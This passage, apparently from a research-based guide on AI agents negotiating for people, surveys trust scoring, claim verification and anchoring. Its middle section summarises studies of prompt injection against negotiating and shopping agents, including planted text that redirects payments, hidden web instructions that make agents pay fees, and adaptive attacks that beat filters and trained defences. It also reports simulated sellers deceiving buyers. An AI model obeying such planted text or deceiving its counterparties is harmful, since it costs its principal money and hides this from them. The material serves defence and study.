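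After each game, the agents updated a trust score between 0 and 1 for every other party, using one of three methods. In one, the agent counted positive observations, such as a confirmed compromise, and negative ones, such as an unexplained reversal, and a formula converted the counts into a score. With *r* positive and *s* negative observations, the basic formula gives (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2), so four positive observations and one negative one give 5/7, or about 0.71. Older observations counted for less. In another method, the model scored behaviour against a fixed rubric, and in the third it chose its own criteria.

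The agents were good at identifying the saboteur. In the main setting, with two stubborn and two flexible honest parties, they gave it the lowest trust score in 82.5 to 100 percent of assessments by the fifth game. The counting formula was the most reliable method across Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, the two models that Sarker and colleagues studied most closely.

But seeing the trust scores didn't significantly increase the number of deals. Grok reached more agreements only when its instructions also explained how to use trust in proposals and votes, which raised agreement by 9 to 23 percentage points compared with having no scores. To test whether the instructions helped only by producing better scores, Sarker and colleagues took the scores formed by agents without the instructions and gave them to Grok agents that had the instructions. Agreement still rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points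 in the setting with one stubborn honest party. Instructions combined with random scores brought no significant gain, so the agents needed both accurate information and directions for using it. Sarker and colleagues call the agreements lost when agents fail to use available trust the "trust–agreement gap".

Deals typically failed when an honest party proposed terms good enough for everyone, but both the saboteur and another honest party holding out for better terms voted against them. These near misses made up about 90 percent of Gemini's failures in the main setting when it had trust scores. The honest party that blocked the deal usually knew who the saboteur was, but almost never realised that the saboteur's opposition made its own vote decisive. Gemini's trust scores were more accurate than the other model's, but it gained less from them, often because it disregarded them.

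Some models don't have this problem. Even without trust scores, DeepSeek V4 Flash reached agreement in 94.5 percent of games and almost never accepted a deal below its minimum. Sarker and colleagues left such models out of the main analysis because they had little room to improve. A principal should therefore test both whether a delegate can produce a warning about another party and whether it acts sensibly on that warning.

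### Which claims to verify, secure or ignore

A delegate should first ask whether a claim would change its decision if true. A rival offer of 50 doesn't matter to a buyer who already plans to pay 60. If the claim matters, the right response depends on when it could be verified.

| Claim | When the truth can come out | Response |
|---|---|---|
| "Somebody offered me 72" | Sometimes before the deal | Ask for the terms and date, and whether the offer still stands |
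| "The brakes work" | Before the deal, or soon after | Inspect, or get a warranty |
| "We'll deliver by Friday" | Only after the deal | Hold back payment or agree on a penalty |
| "I can't go below 70" | Almost never | Ignore it and make an offer |

Checking takes time and money, so a delegate should also estimate what a check is worth. In the rival-offer example, if the buyer's belief that the offer is real is 0.35, a perfect check is worth about 2.4 because it saves the deal when the offer is real. At 0.65, where the delegate can't tell whether to pay or hold out, the check is worth about 4.6. At 0.05 it is worth less than 0.4. A delegate should therefore focus its checking on claims that it is unsure about and that would change its decision. Specific questions also help, because models seem more likely to make misleading statements than to lie outright, and "does that offer still stand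 today?" leaves less room for a statement that is true but misleading.

Some models are persuasive but bad at handling false claims. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) ran tournaments in which one agent described a job candidate, an insurance claim or a used car, and another had a limited budget for checking the description. Among the five models they tested, those that excelled at persuading often lagged at judging, and vice versa. An agent's skill at selling is therefore a poor guide to how well it will buy. Giving the judging agents a summary of strategies from successful past games made them harder to mislead.

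Mahmud and colleagues also found that senders shifted between fabrication, exaggeration and omission as the chance of a check changed. A delegate that secures the main claims should therefore look at what the counterparty has left out. It is a bad sign if a seller doesn't send a photo of the brakes that would take a minute to get, but a lack of proof matters much less when providing it would require a costly inspection.

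When a claim can only be checked later, the delegate can ask the counterparty to stake money on it. Suppose a sound item costs the seller 40, a faulty one costs 20, and either sells for 60 if the buyer believes it is sound. The seller then earns 20 by selling a sound item and 40 by lying about a faulty one. If the seller posts a deposit *E* and loses it with probability *c* after a lie, lying is more profitable than honesty only while *c* × *E* is below 20. If half of the cheated buyers would successfully claim the deposit, it has to be more than 40 to make lying unprofitable. Claiming it must also be worth the buyer's trouble, or *c* will be close to zero.

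*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested deposits like this in a simulated market where GPT-4o ran both buyers and sellers. Sellers misrepresented quality when only ratings restrained them, and deposits reduced the deception. The simulation revealed the true quality after every purchase, but a real buyer may need an independent party to hold the deposit and settle disputes.

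Ratings are a weaker safeguard because a seller can stop caring about them. Lei and colleagues cite research on eBay that found a 44 percent rise in negative feedback before sellers left the site. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), another simulated market, one deceptive principal controls several seller identities, each with its own reputation. A delegate that avoids one identity may buy from another, so it should link a seller's record to a verified person or company where it can.

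### The cost of believing nothing

Ignoring a claim is different from assuming that it is false. Suppose a sound item costs the seller 40 and is worth 80 to the buyer, a faulty one is worth 30 to the buyer, and half of all items are sound. A delegate that gives no weight to the seller's assurances should value an item at 55, so a deal for a sound one is still possible. A delegate that treats every assurance as a lie values the item at 30 and will never buy a sound one, because that is less than the seller's cost.

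Too much suspicion of claimed rival offers also reduces a buyer's expected surplus. If only 10 percent of sellers without an offer would invent one, a delegate that always holds out for 60 loses the item 81 percent of the time. Its expected surplus is 3.8, compared with 7 from paying 73. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which people sometimes relied too much on biased messages and sometimes discounted information too heavily. A principal who has just been cheated may be tempted to overcorrect by instructing a delegate to trust nobody.

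Whole markets can suffer from the same problem. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated services such as repairs, where the expert knows what the customer needs and the customer doesn't. When agents met only once and the expert had no liability, most customers stayed away. Over 16 rounds most of them came back, but they got no better at telling which experts to trust. They judged experts by low prices and ignored how much an expert could earn by cheating.

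## Keeping the other side's messages from acting as instructions

Unlike a false claim, a prompt injection can harm a delegate without convincing it of anything, because the model treats a passage written by the counterparty as if the delegate's own principal had written it. The passage might be an instruction to accept the current offer, reveal the delegate's limit or ignore rival sellers.

### Why a model can't firmly separate instructions from information

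Older software had a similar problem. In an attack called SQL injection, someone types a command into a form field meant for something like a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the program's own command and the contents of the field separately, so that the database never runs the contents. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no equivalent separation. A model receives one stretch of text and predicts the next word or part of a word. Developers can label some of the text as untrusted, but the label is just more text. They can also train the model to ignore commands in that part, but this only makes the model less likely to obey them. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection.

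Suspicious messages are harder to handle in negotiation than in email. An email assistant can skip them, but a negotiating agent that skips an offer may lose the deal. Cosentino and colleagues ran car negotiations in which the prompt for each turn repeated the whole dialogue so far. With this design, a command planted in the second message stays in the prompt until the talks end.

David C also passes on a rule of thumb that when a model processes text from some party, its powers should drop to those of that party. For example, an assistant that reads strangers' emails shouldn't be able to do anything a stranger couldn't. A delegate with authority to close a deal can't follow this rule, because it must be able to accept an offer for the buyer right after reading the seller's message, and the seller has no right to do that.

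The counterparty can put a command in its own messages, as one entry in the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues did. It then sees each reply and can adjust its next attempt. It can also plant a command in a product listing or on a web page, where the text may affect every agent that looks it up. It can also influence the delegate without a command, through the format of a price, the order of a list or a comment beside the figures. A delegate that never obeyed the other side's commands would still be vulnerable to this last method.

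### Planted text in a simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested planted text in a market that Microsoft built for experiments. AI agents represented the customers and the businesses, which were Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received proposals and paid for one. The smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one had 100 customers and 300 businesses. All the data was artificial.

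Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of its items, and any other order was worth nothing. So if the items cost $10 on average, a customer who paid $10 gained $10 from the right order and lost $10 on a wrong one.

Some businesses then put manipulative text in their descriptions. Bansal and colleagues compared an honest description with five tactics: fake credentials, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors, a plain injected command to choose the business, and a stronger injection that posed as an emergency warning against competitors. They counted how many of three possible payments went to the manipulative business.

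Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any tactic. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of them, with averages usually below 1, although Gemini's was 1.6 for the strong injection in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Injections often redirected all of their payments to the manipulative business, and fake credentials and invented popularity also worked well on the two small models. Qwen3-14B rarely paid a manipulator, mainly because it rarely managed to pay anyone. A security test should therefore also count the good deals a delegate completes.

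The customers' agents had another weakness that a business could exploit without manipulative text. They accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never accepted the third. GPT-4.1 was the least biased, but even in its best case it chose the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent. Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation best, yet in some conditions it took the first proposal every time. A business could therefore win customers by replying quickly instead of offering a better price. The order of search results affected the stronger models much less, and they chose about equally among three identical businesses regardless of position in the list.

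Taking the first proposal harms the customer only if another is better. Customers generally did worse when their agents saw more search results. When the list grew from three results to a hundred, total customer gains fell by 4.3 percent for GPT-4o, 44 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose early proposals they then accept. A principal could reduce this risk by having the delegate wait until a set time and then compare all the proposals together.

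### Planted text on live websites

Criminals already use injections on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the security company Zscaler, describes a website disguised as software documentation. Text hidden from human visitors presented a $3 licence fee as a routine step in solving a programming problem. Zscaler gave an agent the ability to browse and pay, and tested it with 26 models. Four paid the fee: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two Llama models from Meta.

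The test used no real money and set no spending limit. The missing limit probably matters little, since most limits would allow a $3 fee. A Zscaler director told SC Media in July 2026 that the attackers may have chosen small amounts for this reason. It isn't clear whether the website has fooled a real agent. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested. Zscaler sells protection against such attacks, which is a reason for some caution about how common they are.

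A second website impersonated a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings and was labelled as the official address in hidden text. Two of the 26 models accepted this in at least one version of the test. GPT-5.4 did so when it saw the fake site among other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it saw the fake site alone. No model did so when it could also see the real site. A delegate that must confirm a supplier's identity should therefore start from an address its principal has provided, not from search results.

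### Changing a number without giving a command

Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, studied agents that set prices for competing firms. In each of 300 rounds, two or three firms chose prices at the same time, and customers bought more from the cheaper ones. The attacker could edit the market information that a rival's agent received, but not the agent's instructions. The attacker could write a price in cents instead of dollars, list the firms in a different order, or add a sentence of commentary, such as a remark that demand was weakening. Demand in the simulation was fixed, so the remark carried no information.

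Lee and Park measured the effect with an index of average profit across the firms:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 if firms earn what normal competition would give them and 1 if they earn as much as a monopoly. With the costs and demand in this simulation, it is about −1.95 when they earn nothing. These are the results with two firms:

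| Model | Δ without the remark | Δ with the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.72 | −0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | −1.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | −1.95 |
| Gemma-9B | −0.15 | −3.84 |

Repeating one gloomy sentence each round wiped out nearly all the profit of firms run by GPT-4o and made firms run by Gemma-9B sell at a loss. Neutral sentences in the same place had no clear effect in any of nine separate comparisons, so the content of the remark seems to matter, not just the extra text. Larger models were not reliably safer. The effect on Alibaba's Qwen models nearly doubled between the 7B and 14B versions, then fell at 32B and 72B.

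Changes of format and order had less predictable effects. For Llama-8B, format changes raised the index by 1.28 on average and order changes raised it by 0.99, which means higher profits. The effects on other models varied in size and direction, so an attacker would have to know which model it was facing to use these changes well.

In this market the attack could also hurt the attacker, because the other firm's price moved by 83 to 99 percent as much as the target's. In haggling, a buyer who gets a seller's delegate to lower its price keeps the saving, so the same weakness could be more profitable to exploit, although Lee and Park didn't test this. In a real negotiation, a remark about demand might also be true, so the delegate should treat it like any other claim by the other side.

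### Choosing a model that resists injection

Developers can train models to give their instructions priority over commands in other text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from late 2025. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, hide this in its answer to the user. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5 percent of attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5 percent). A model's general ability did not predict its resistance well.

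Success grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts and didn't level off. If attempts were independent, a 0.5 percent success rate would give an attacker a 39 percent chance of at least one success in 100 tries and a 92 percent chance in 500. But real attempts aren't independent, and contestants beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, so a particular delegate might withstand hundreds of attempts or fail much sooner.

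An attacker can also develop attacks on one model and use them on another. The 44 attacks in the contest's benchmark that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models, depending on the model, whereas attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. The contestants had some advantages over a normal counterparty: they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they had only one message per conversation, while a counterparty in a negotiation can try again in every round.

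Some injections still work on newer models. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports that, of 30 standard injections tried on two coding agents, seven worked on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and five on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. That difference could easily be chance. However, Claude Code completed only 36.7 percent of its tasks under attack, compared with 70 percent for Codex, so it may have gained some of its apparent safety by being less useful.

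*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in documents that models use to write compliance records. Claude Sonnet 5 never followed a command to override its instructions, and attacks meant to leak data worked on it 2 percent of the time. But the average success rate across all attack types was 10.7 percent, so at least one type must have worked far more often. GPT-4o resisted 70 percent of the override commands, but attacks meant to falsify the record worked every time. For a negotiating agent, a false delivery date or cost in its notes could be as damaging as an open command to accept an offer.

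### Filters and labels under attack

A filter is a separate program that checks incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an injection. In *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026), a filter cut the success rate of one type of attack on the model Qwen3-235B from 37.6 to 7.4 percent. Marking where the outside text began and ended didn't help, and the attack still succeeded 38.2 percent of the time. With no defence, about four in five successful attacks of this type were covert, so a principal shouldn't rely on the delegate's own summary to learn whether one has happened.

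These attacks were fixed in advance. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences, some of them designed against other kinds of attack, by repeatedly changing the attack text until it got through. In the automated attacks, a program proposed a wording, scored the result and used the score to write the next one. More than 500 people also tried to beat the defences by hand in a contest.

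Most of the defences failed against adaptive attacks. One defence highlighted the trusted text and another repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks got past them as little as 1 percent of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2 percent for fixed attacks to 96 percent for adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks beat three of the four filters more than 90 percent of the time and the fourth 71 percent of the time. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions both times. It failed 76 percent of the time against an attacker who didn't know how it worked and 95 percent against one who did.

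Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and those attacking filters could see each filter's confidence score. The aim was to test whether a defence could be beaten, not how much effort that would take. A counterparty haggling over a $60 item is unlikely to make the effort, but one that expects to meet the same commercial agent in thousands of negotiations might. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters are still worth having against careless attackers. David C suggests logging failed attempts to use tools as well, because an attacker usually has to refine an attack before it works.

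Filtering messages is especially hard in negotiation because honest ones are full of instructions. Suppliers normally write things like "Send the signed order by Friday" and "confirm the quantity before we ship." Many of the attacks that got past the filters also looked like routine business requirements. A filter strict enough to stop these attacks would probably block real offers too, and the principal would lose those deals.

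### Passing on only the terms

A stronger form of separation keeps the counterparty's text away from the part of the system that decides how to respond. One component could read each message and pass on only a few fields, such as a price of 74 and delivery in five days, and another could choose the reply without seeing the message itself. Dziemian and colleagues, like David C, favour restricting what untrusted text can affect and enforcing limits outside the model.

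Lee and Park tested a simple version of this idea. A program removed the line of market commentary and standardised some of the price formats before the pricing agent saw them. With the gloomy comment removed, the index rose from −1.88 to 0.08 for GPT-4o and from −3.84 to 0.36 for Gemma-9B. This was an easy test because every comment had the same label, and the program deleted any line with that label. A counterparty could put the same comment in the middle of an ordinary sentence. Limits on the price itself restored less profit, since an agent barred from selling below cost could still sell at close to cost.

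Passing on only the terms can also leave out useful information. A supplier might explain that it could deliver sooner if the buyer took a different colour, which could benefit both sides. That explanation would never reach the part of the system that decides unless someone had provided a field for it. The component that reads the messages is also still a language model, so an injection could make it report a price of 47 as 74. A conventional program can guard against this by comparing the figure with the counterparty's formal offer before the delegate accepts. Such a check can't show whether a correctly copied claim, such as a rival bid of 72, is true.

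## Guarding against opening offers and other predictable habits

A seller can influence a delegate by opening with a high price, even if the delegate sees only the terms of each message. The opening price can act as an anchor, an early number that pulls later offers towards it although it carries little information. A counterparty that has learned how a delegate reacts to anchors, or how it makes concessions, can exploit the same habit in every negotiation with it.

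### When a first offer is information

The only useful thing a buyer normally learns from an opening ask is a price the seller would accept. If a seller opens at 55 and the buyer's delegate was aiming for 60, the delegate should aim lower. An ask can also reveal the seller's cost if sellers with higher costs open higher. A delegate that always asks for twice the seller's cost reveals that cost in its first message. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating models, randomly varies how harshly the simulated counterparty opens, because otherwise the tested agent could nearly work out the counterparty's reservation value from the opening price.

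Suppose a seller asks 130 for an item worth 80 to the buyer. Any seller can ask 130, whatever the item cost, so the buyer's delegate learns very little from the ask and shouldn't raise its own offer in response.

A strong link between first and final offers doesn't prove anchoring, because some opening offers carry information. If sellers with higher costs open higher, they will tend to settle higher too, even against a buyer who isn't swayed by the opening offer.

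### What happens when a delegate splits the difference

Suppose each side in turn proposes the midpoint of the last two offers. If the seller opens at 100 and the buyer answers 40, the next offers are 70, 55, 62.5 and 58.75, and they close in on 60. In general, the price converges to

(first offer + 2 × second offer) / 3

To see why, call the last two offers *a* and *b*, so the next one is (*a* + *b*)/2. The older offer plus twice the newer one is *a* + 2*b* before this step and *b* + 2 × (*a* + *b*)/2 = *a* + 2*b* after it, so this sum never changes. Once both sides reach a common price *p*, the sum is 3*p*, which gives the formula.

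If the seller opens at 130 instead and the buyer still answers 40, the price converges to 70. The surplus of a buyer who values the item at 80 then falls from 20 to 10, only because the seller named a higher opening price. An opening of 157 would raise the price to 79. The buyer's delegate could bring the price back to 60 by answering 130 with 25, since the second offer counts twice as much as the first in the final price.

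The seller does even better if only the delegate splits the difference. Suppose the seller asks for 79 and keeps repeating it. A delegate that starts at 40 will then offer 59.5, 69.25 and about 74.1, giving up most of its surplus in three concessions.

A counterparty can learn to exploit opening offers without being told to. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a buyer that learned through training to open very low and raise its offer in small steps. In one transcript, the buyer had a budget of $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The buyer said it could go no higher than $30, and the deal closed at that price, leaving the buyer with 79 percent of the surplus.

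### First and final prices in older and newer models

Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, found signs that opening offers sway GPT-4. On their test platform, NegotiationArena, GPT-4 sold an item to a copy of itself 100 times. The seller's cost was a random number between 20 and 40, the buyer's value was a random number between 60 and 80, and the seller always made the first offer. The rank correlation between the first and final prices was 0.716, where 1 means that a higher first price always went with a higher final price. Each new offer also tended to follow the midpoint of the previous two.

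*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) repeated this experiment with newer models and found correlations of 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Gemini's correlation stayed between 0.90 and 0.92, while Claude's rose from 0.71 at the lowest setting to 0.90 at the highest.

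These figures don't show that anchoring has become worse since GPT-4. Ríos and colleagues expressed both prices as positions between the seller's cost (0) and the buyer's value (1), which can create a correlation by itself. Suppose every seller opened at 50 and every deal closed at 48. With a cost of 20 and a value of 60, the positions would be 0.75 and 0.70. With a cost of 40 and a value of 80, they would be 0.25 and 0.20. The positions would rise and fall together even though every seller opened at the same price. Openings in the experiment did cluster at 50.

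Cosentino and colleagues studied deals with ten terms, where a price anchor might matter less. In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the first price predicted the final price far better than did the importance either side attached to price. But they show this only in a plot, without a coefficient, and for one main model, Qwen3-235B. Their replication with DeepSeek-R1 doesn't include the comparison. They also prompted both agents to converge and to treat any deal above their reservation value as better than none, which may have encouraged the agents to settle near the first price.

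### Experiments that changed the opening

It is more informative to change only the opening offer. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) did this in negotiations over the sale of a camera. The table gives the average final price in dollars.

| Buyer's model | Seller opens at 520 | Seller opens at 550 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 432.1 | 444.6 | 422.6 |
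| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 455.4 | 470.2 | 434.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 476.0 | 481.4 | 485.6 |

A $30 increase in the ask raised the price by $5 to $15. Splitting the difference would have raised it by $10, a third of the increase, if the buyer's first reply had stayed the same. Chance could account for some of these small differences, and all three models are now old.

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) told sellers to open above their target price but let them choose how far above. In some trials, they also warned the buyer about this tactic. They ran 322 negotiations in each condition, over 161 items from a dataset of Craigslist haggling. A buyer scored 1 for paying its target price, 0 for paying an assumed maximum, and below 0 for paying more.

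| Buyer's model | Fall in score after a high opening | Fall when warned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ | 0.26 | 0.00 |

o1 and QwQ are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply. QwQ was developed from Qwen2.5, so that pair gives the cleaner comparison, and QwQ did better with or without a warning. But o1 lost about as much as GPT-4o unless it had been warned. The evidence that reasoning protects an unwarned buyer therefore comes down to one model out of two.

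Telling sellers to open high probably changed more than their opening offers. In one example with GPT-4o on both sides, the seller of an apartment opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150. When told to open high, it started at $2,750 and settled for $2,450, conceding $100 less than before. Some of the loss in the table may therefore come from harder bargaining rather than from the anchor.

The buyers often reported more satisfaction even though they had done worse. This happened after the high opening in 32 of the 50 pairs of GPT-4o negotiations that Takenami and colleagues examined, apparently because the buyer counted the discount from an inflated price as a success. A buyer agent's reported satisfaction is therefore an unreliable measure of how good a deal is for its principal.

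Researchers disagree about whether better models solve the problem. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared four leading models with human negotiators and concluded that better models did not negotiate better. This is compatible with the QwQ result, because a model can resist one seller tactic and still bargain poorly overall. But none of the models in the experiments that varied the opening offer is recent, so a principal should run the same test on the delegate it intends to use, giving it two different opening prices for the same item.

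### Other habits a counterparty can learn

The models studied by Shah and colleagues tended to open at one end of the zone of possible agreement, whatever their bargaining power, while the human negotiators adapted to the situation. The other side can easily prepare for an agent that opens the same way in every situation, and such an agent gains little from a strong outside option.

In the trials by Ríos and colleagues, sellers tended to open at 50 or another multiple of 5, although their costs varied between 20 and 40. A buyer can infer little about the seller's cost from an ask of 50, but a seller whose cost is 40 then has only 10 to concede, even if the buyer would pay 80. This may help explain why, when a model bargained against itself, sellers did better in narrow zones and buyers did better in wide ones. The advantage switched at a width of about 50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 65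 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some delegates concede on a fixed curve. De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, simulated a freight market in which one rule-based agent made each concession smaller than the last by a constant ratio. A counterparty could use two such concessions to predict the rest. If a seller asks for 100, then 90, then 85, each step is half the last. The remaining steps of 2.5, 1.25 and so on add up to 5, so its asks will approach 80. On its last turn, the agent accepts any price within its limit, so a counterparty that knows the deadline might do better by waiting.

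The other side gains even more by waiting when an agent concedes late. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) includes a simulated carrier whose concessions follow *t*⁵. If *t* is the share of ten rounds that has passed and the carrier has $600 to concede, it gives up about $19 by round 5, $101 by round 7 and $354 by round 9. A broker who recognises the curve has no reason to settle in round 5.

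Software that exploits such patterns already exists. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes an agent built for negotiation competitions that estimates how stubborn its opponent is from the offers it receives. Near the deadline, the agent makes large concessions to a stubborn opponent but none to one it expects to give way anyway, so a delegate with a record of conceding would get nothing extra.

A counterparty could also exploit differences between companies' models. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, when each company's models bargained with themselves, buyers received on average 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen. The most capable Qwen model kept only 27 percent when it sold to other companies' models. A buyer who learns that a seller uses Qwen might therefore hold out longer, although a new version or a different prompt could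 change these averages.

Buyers with large budgets can make particularly poor counteroffers. Zhu and colleagues found that richer buyers settled early and got smaller discounts. Bianchi and colleagues made the item worth about ten times as much to a GPT-4 buyer as it cost the seller. The buyer then offered more than the asking price in 41 percent of trials, compared with 11 percent in the normal game. Telling it to be self-interested made no significant difference. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 believed it had to meet the seller in the middle, even when the middle of its own range was above the asking price.

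Bigger numbers don't always hurt the buyer, however. When Bianchi and colleagues multiplied the cost, the buyer's value and the buyer's money by the same factor, the buyer paid a smaller share of its money. The problem seems to arise when the buyer's value is high compared with the seller's price.

Agents can also concede without getting anything back. In the car negotiations run by Cosentino and colleagues, buyers got the option they preferred in 63 to 91 percent of conflicts over features such as the interior or warranty. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior got almost the same price as those who didn't, with an average difference of less than $1,000. A buyer who knows this can ask for an expensive interior before discussing the price. Making agents write down what they would give and what they wanted in return didn't solve the problem. Among agents that knew each other's preferences,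 it raised the share of failed negotiations from 13 to 20 percent without making the deals clearly more efficient.

Reversed concessions are another weakness. Oh and colleagues observed a GPT-4o-mini buyer that offered $480, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, returned to $480 and closed the deal. A seller who has seen this before can treat the delegate's highest offer as still available, even after the delegate withdraws it.

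### Setting the delegate's own numbers first

A delegate should settle its target, limit and opening offer before it reads any price from the other side. The principal can enforce this by having a separate run of the model choose these figures, using the same outside evidence that sets the benchmark for the deal. The delegate that reads the messages then receives the figures and changes them only in response to facts it has checked. This goes further than warning the delegate about anchors. When Takenami and colleagues tested such warnings, at least half of the loss remained for all four ordinary models.

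The delegate can then judge every price by its own figures. Eight of the nine non-language-model agents in the freight tournament use the score

(price − worst acceptable price) / (target price − worst acceptable price)

and treat anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. For a buyer with a limit of 80 and a target of 50, a price of 74 scores 0.2 and a price of 65 scores 0.5. Asks of 100 and 130 both score 0, so the higher one gives the delegate no reason to offer more.

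The two strongest of these agents beat language models in 32 of 36 comparisons and lost none. This is limited evidence that the formula defends against anchoring, because de Avila-Armenta and colleagues didn't test anchoring separately. The nine language models had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, so most were much smaller than the leading commercial models.

A formula can also be too rigid. Oh and colleagues tested a method that raises the buyer's offer in equal steps from 50 to 100 percent of its budget. Six models using this method closed only 36.2 percent of single-product negotiations with a DeepSeek-V3.2 seller, compared with 96.4 percent when they chose their own offers. Any seller who recognises the schedule can also infer that the buyer will eventually offer its whole budget.

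The method that Oh and colleagues propose is more flexible. They gave the models a scoring formula as feedback, which led them to estimate the seller's cost from its moves and calculate what a deal would be worth. The models then closed 96.6 percent of the same negotiations, with better average scores. However, one part of the score measures how far the price has fallen from the seller's opening:

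(opening ask − final price) / (opening ask − seller's cost)

If the cost is 40 and the final price is 70, this part of the reward is 0.50 after an ask of 100 and 0.67 after an ask of 130. The higher ask raises the reward even though the deal is the same. A principal who borrows this method should leave that part out and reward the delegate only for what the final terms are worth.

A program can prevent some mistakes by checking, before a buyer's offer goes out, that it is no higher than the lowest price the seller has already offered. This would have blocked the poor counteroffers that GPT-4 made when it valued the item highly. The delegate can also open first, which lowered the price for two of the three buyers in the camera test. Opening first is riskier when the principal has little idea of the seller's cost, because a buyer who opens at 60 will never find out that the seller would have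 taken 45.

### Making concessions harder to predict

Random variation can stop the other side from working out a delegate's limit from a single offer. Suppose a buyer's delegate always opens at 60 percent of its limit. A seller who knows this can work out from an opening of 45 that the limit is 75. If the delegate instead picks a percentage between 50 and 70 at random, the seller can only work out that the limit is between about 64 and 90. The delegate can also vary the size and timing of its concessions, and sometimes hold its price for a round. This variation may lose some deals when the other side is impatient. It also offers less protection against a counterparty that meets the delegate thousands of times, or one that can rehearse against a copy of the model, because either can learn the average pattern.

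The delegate's behaviour at the deadline should vary too. If a buyer's delegate accepts any price up to 80 on its last turn, a seller with a cost of 40 can wait and then ask for 79, for a gain of 39. Suppose instead that the delegate always accepts 70 but refuses 79 with probability *q*. The seller expects to gain (1 − *q*) × 39 by asking for 79, compared with 30 by asking for 70, so it does better with 70 if *q* is above about 23 percent. Each refusal costs the buyer only 1. This works only if the seller knows that the delegate sometimes refuses, and if the principal lets the delegate refuse a deal that is slightly better than none.

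## Resisting pressure, pleading and invented stories

A delegate that has decided its target and limit in advance can still give money away because the other side begs, insults it, sets a deadline or cites a rule against paying more. These tactics don't make the deal better for the principal, but they work on some language models, even when the story sounds absurd.

### Separating the facts from the pressure

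Many appeals contain a factual claim, which the delegate can handle like any other. Suppose a seller writes that she is behind on her rent and needs 75 today for an item worth 80 to the delegate's principal. Her rent doesn't change that value. If she really needs cash today, she has a weak outside option and would probably take less than a seller who can wait. The plea is a reason to pay more only if the principal cares what happens to her.

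Models can interpret the same kind of plea in opposite ways. In one example of model reasoning from *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), the model decides that an emotional appeal "seems like a negotiation tactic" and plans a low counteroffer. In another, the model concludes from the other side's emotional state that "this is truly their bottom line". An agent that reasons the second way has accepted a claim about the other side's reservation value that it cannot check.

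A deadline matters only if the offer is worth taking. A buyer's delegate with a better price elsewhere can let the offer expire, whether or not the deadline is real. A seller who cites a company policy against going below 75 is only stating a limit, which the delegate can ignore. Insults contain no information about the deal, so the delegate shouldn't concede to stop them or punish the seller for them. If the item is worth 80 to the buyer, paying 65 to a rude seller still leaves a surplus of 15.

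### Why a model might play along

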